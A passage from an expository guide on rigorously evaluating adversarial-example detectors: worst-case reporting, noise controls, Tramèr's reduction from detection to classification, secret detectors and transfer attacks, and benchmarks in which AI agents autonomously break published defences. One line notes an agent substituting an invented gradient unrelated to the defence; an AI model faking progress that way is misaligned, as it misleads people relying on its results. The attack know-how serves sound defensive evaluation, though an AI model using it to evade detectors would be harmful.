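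An average AUC of 0.94 would make this detector look good, even though it misses 35% of adversarial examples from the worst-case attack at 5% FPR. The report should therefore give that worst-case undetected rate beside the AUC. With 1,000 images, the sampling error on this rate is about 3 percentage points either way. That range does not account for untested attacks, so the true worst case could be much higher.

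The report should also include the classifier's clean accuracy, the number of steps and starts, every value of λ and κ, and each attack's success rate. Releasing the code and trained models lets others try attacks that the tester did not think of. Carlini and colleagues mention that, in the re-evaluation of the 2018 conference defences, rebuilding the defences took five times as long as attacking them.

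### Random noise and larger budgets

Random noise is useful as an attack and as a control. As an attack, it should do worse than PGD, and the guidelines suggest checking this with at least 10,000 random perturbations per image.

Testing the detector on random noise, as a control, helps show what it responds to. If the tester moves every colour value up or down at random by exactly ε, the perturbation is at least as large in L∞ and L2 as any the attack may use, except where values are clipped at black or white. A detector that flags this noise as often as it flags adversarial examples may be responding only to the size of the change. That may be acceptable in some uses, but a defender whose cameras produce noisy images would get many false alarms.

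Testers can check the attack again by running it at larger budgets with the detector in place. Every perturbation allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 16/255, so the true undetected rate cannot fall as the budget grows. If a tester measures an undetected rate of 35% at 8/255 and 20% at 16/255, the attack at the larger budget has made perturbations larger than necessary, and the detector has flagged them. The tester should count every image that got through at 8/255 as undetected at 16/255 too, then improve the attack.

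With reconstruction-based detectors, it is easy to mistake a weak attack for a strong detector, because the reconstruction error tends to grow with the perturbation. MagNet's better results at larger budgets on CIFAR-10 mean that the attacks were not choosing the best perturbation within their budget.

With no limit on perturbation size, the attack can replace the image with a clean image of another class that the detector accepts, so the undetected rate should eventually reach 100%.

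### What a detection claim implies about classification

Even a careful tester may miss the best attack, so it helps to have a check that does not depend on finding it. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that a robust detector can be used to build a robust classifier for perturbations half as large.

Call a system of classifier and detector robust on an image x at distance ε if it accepts x and labels it correctly, and if it either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of x. The new classifier handles a possibly attacked image x̂ as follows:

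1. Run the system on x̂. If it accepts the image, output its label.
2. If it rejects the image, search within ε/2 of x̂ for any image that it accepts, and output the label of that one.

Suppose x̂ is within ε/2 of x. The search in step 2 can find at least one accepted image, because x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts it. Any accepted image x′ that the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, by the triangle inequality. The system is robust at that distance, so its label for x′ is correct. The new classifier therefore correctly labels every x̂ within ε/2 of x.

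This classifier is impractical because it has to find an accepted image among all those within ε/2, and for a neural network no known method can guarantee that in reasonable time. The theorem does not show that robust detection is impossible, or that it would give anyone a usable classifier. Tramèr argues that such a result would still be surprising, because the construction needs no additional training data, and a shortage of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power. This is a judgement about current techniques, and someone may yet find a way to use extra computation to make classifiers more robust.

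To use the result as a plausibility test, the tester needs the share of images on which the whole system is robust. Tramèr bounds it from published rates:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (FPR + miss rate + clean error)

The miss rate is the share of attacks that evade the detector, and the clean error is the share of ordinary images the classifier misclassifies. AUC alone does not give a useful bound.

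If the classifier in the worked report has a clean error of 5%, the worst-case figures give 1 − (0.05 + 0.35 + 0.05), or 55%. The cross-entropy result alone would give 86%. At a detection budget of 8/255, the cross-entropy result would imply a classifier with 86% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best comparable classifier that Tramèr cites, from 2021 and trained without outside data, had about 79%. Only the cross-entropy result exceeds that, which makes it suspicious.

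Current comparisons should use newer classifiers. The highest robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 73.71%, which is directly relevant to detectors tested at 16/255. For a detector tested at 8/255, the tester would have to attack the same classifier at 4/255, where its accuracy must lie between 73.71% and its clean accuracy of 93.68%. For CIFAR-100, the highest robust accuracy at 8/255 is 42.66%.

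The choice of leaderboard column also matters. Bunzel names the MeanSparse classifier as the most robust on CIFAR-10, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. RobustBench also lists the lowest accuracy under any known attack, which is 73.10% for MeanSparse, after attacks using BPDA. The leading classifier trained on 300 million extra synthetic images, so it is a high standard for a detector that learned only from CIFAR-10.

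Tramèr applied the test to 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any existing one. One detector reported robust accuracy of at least 75% on CIFAR-10 at an L2 distance of 2.9, while the best classifier reached 30% at half that distance. Feature squeezing's results on ImageNet implied a classifier with robust accuracy of at least 67%, compared with 54% for the best existing one. Most of the 12 detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, and their designers had not claimed any advance in classification.

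Defences with proven robustness fit the theorem well. On CIFAR-10, one proven classifier has 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a proven detector has 37% at 8/255. These figures don't depend on the strength of any attack, so they are good evidence that rejecting images increases the distance at which a defence is robust by roughly a factor of two and little more.

Passing the test does not prove that a detector works, however. Roth and colleagues' detector, which adds random noise to its input, passed because its implied robust accuracy at 4/255 was 66%, below the best classifier's 79%. Yet Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced its detection rate to zero.

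### When the detector is secret

Some defenders object that it is unrealistic to assume an attacker has full knowledge of the detector. Eddoubi and colleagues accept that deployed detectors of AI-generated images are typically proprietary or available only through queries. Without the autoencoder, an attacker cannot compute the gradient of its reconstruction error. Jiang and colleagues' transferred attacks had weak results, which gives the objection some support. A detector that stops careless attackers may also be worth running even if an expert could evade it.

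The usual reply is Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except a small key is public. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it through queries. An autoencoder's weights meet neither condition well, because replacing them means training and calibrating a new detector, and every accepted or rejected image gives the attacker information about the score. MagNet's random choice of autoencoder was meant to serve as a proper key, but it also failed.

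Attacks can also transfer to detectors that the attacker has never seen. Eddoubi and colleagues optimised perturbations against seven open detectors together, and the resulting images lowered the performance of every other detector they tried. In one case, noise computed on a single open detector changed a commercial service's verdict on a generated image from fake, with 70% confidence, to real, with 91%. These detectors look for generated images, so the result is only indirect evidence about detectors of adversarial examples. Eddoubi and colleagues say that failing their test shows a detector is not robust, but that a detector that passes may still be vulnerable to an attack designed for it.

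Carlini and Wagner's 2017 survey included attackers who do not know that the detector exists, and later papers cited it to justify testing only against such attackers. The 2019 guidelines say that Carlini and Wagner regret not having been clearer, since they included these attackers only to show that some defences failed even against them. A defender with a real secret can still report results for a weaker attacker, but should name the secret and give the full-knowledge result alongside, so that readers can see how much worse the detector would do if the secret leaked.

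### Attacks built by AI agents

Designing an attack for each detector takes expert time, and few researchers do it. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues estimated that only one paper re-evaluated existing defences for every ten that proposed new ones. AI agents may change this. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues tested whether language models could break published defences without human help.

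They began with more than 600,000 papers and narrowed these to 211 varied defences with public code, most of which they could not get to run. The final benchmark has 51 implementations of real defences and 24 simplified ones from a teaching course. For each, the agent receives the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions of the images. An attack succeeds if it cuts the defence's accuracy to less than half its clean accuracy.

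The agent runs the defence, makes it differentiable, tries a single FGSM step and then extends that to PGD. In the first version of the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best model on real defences. It completed these four stages for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 defences, so it broke 21%. Many failures came from awkward code, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of one software library. Others came from gradients that existed but were useless. In one case, a model replaced a non-differentiable component with an invented gradient unrelated to the defence. When PGD failed because of obfuscated gradients, the model never found the right fix.

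Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the simplified teaching defences but only 13% of the real ones. In the version published later in 2025 by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 broke 79% and 30%, and several agents together broke 87% and 37%. Newer models would probably do better. In *Claudini* (2026), agents devised attacks on language models that beat more than 30 existing methods, though they did much worse without those methods to build on.

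Adding an agent to the set of attacks is already cheap, at $0.51 to $3.74 per defence in the first version of the benchmark. The tester can easily verify an agent's successes by checking that the images stay within the budget, fool the classifier and pass the detector. Those images should count towards the worst-case result like any others. An agent's failure is much weaker evidence, since it may only mean that the agent could not get the code to run.
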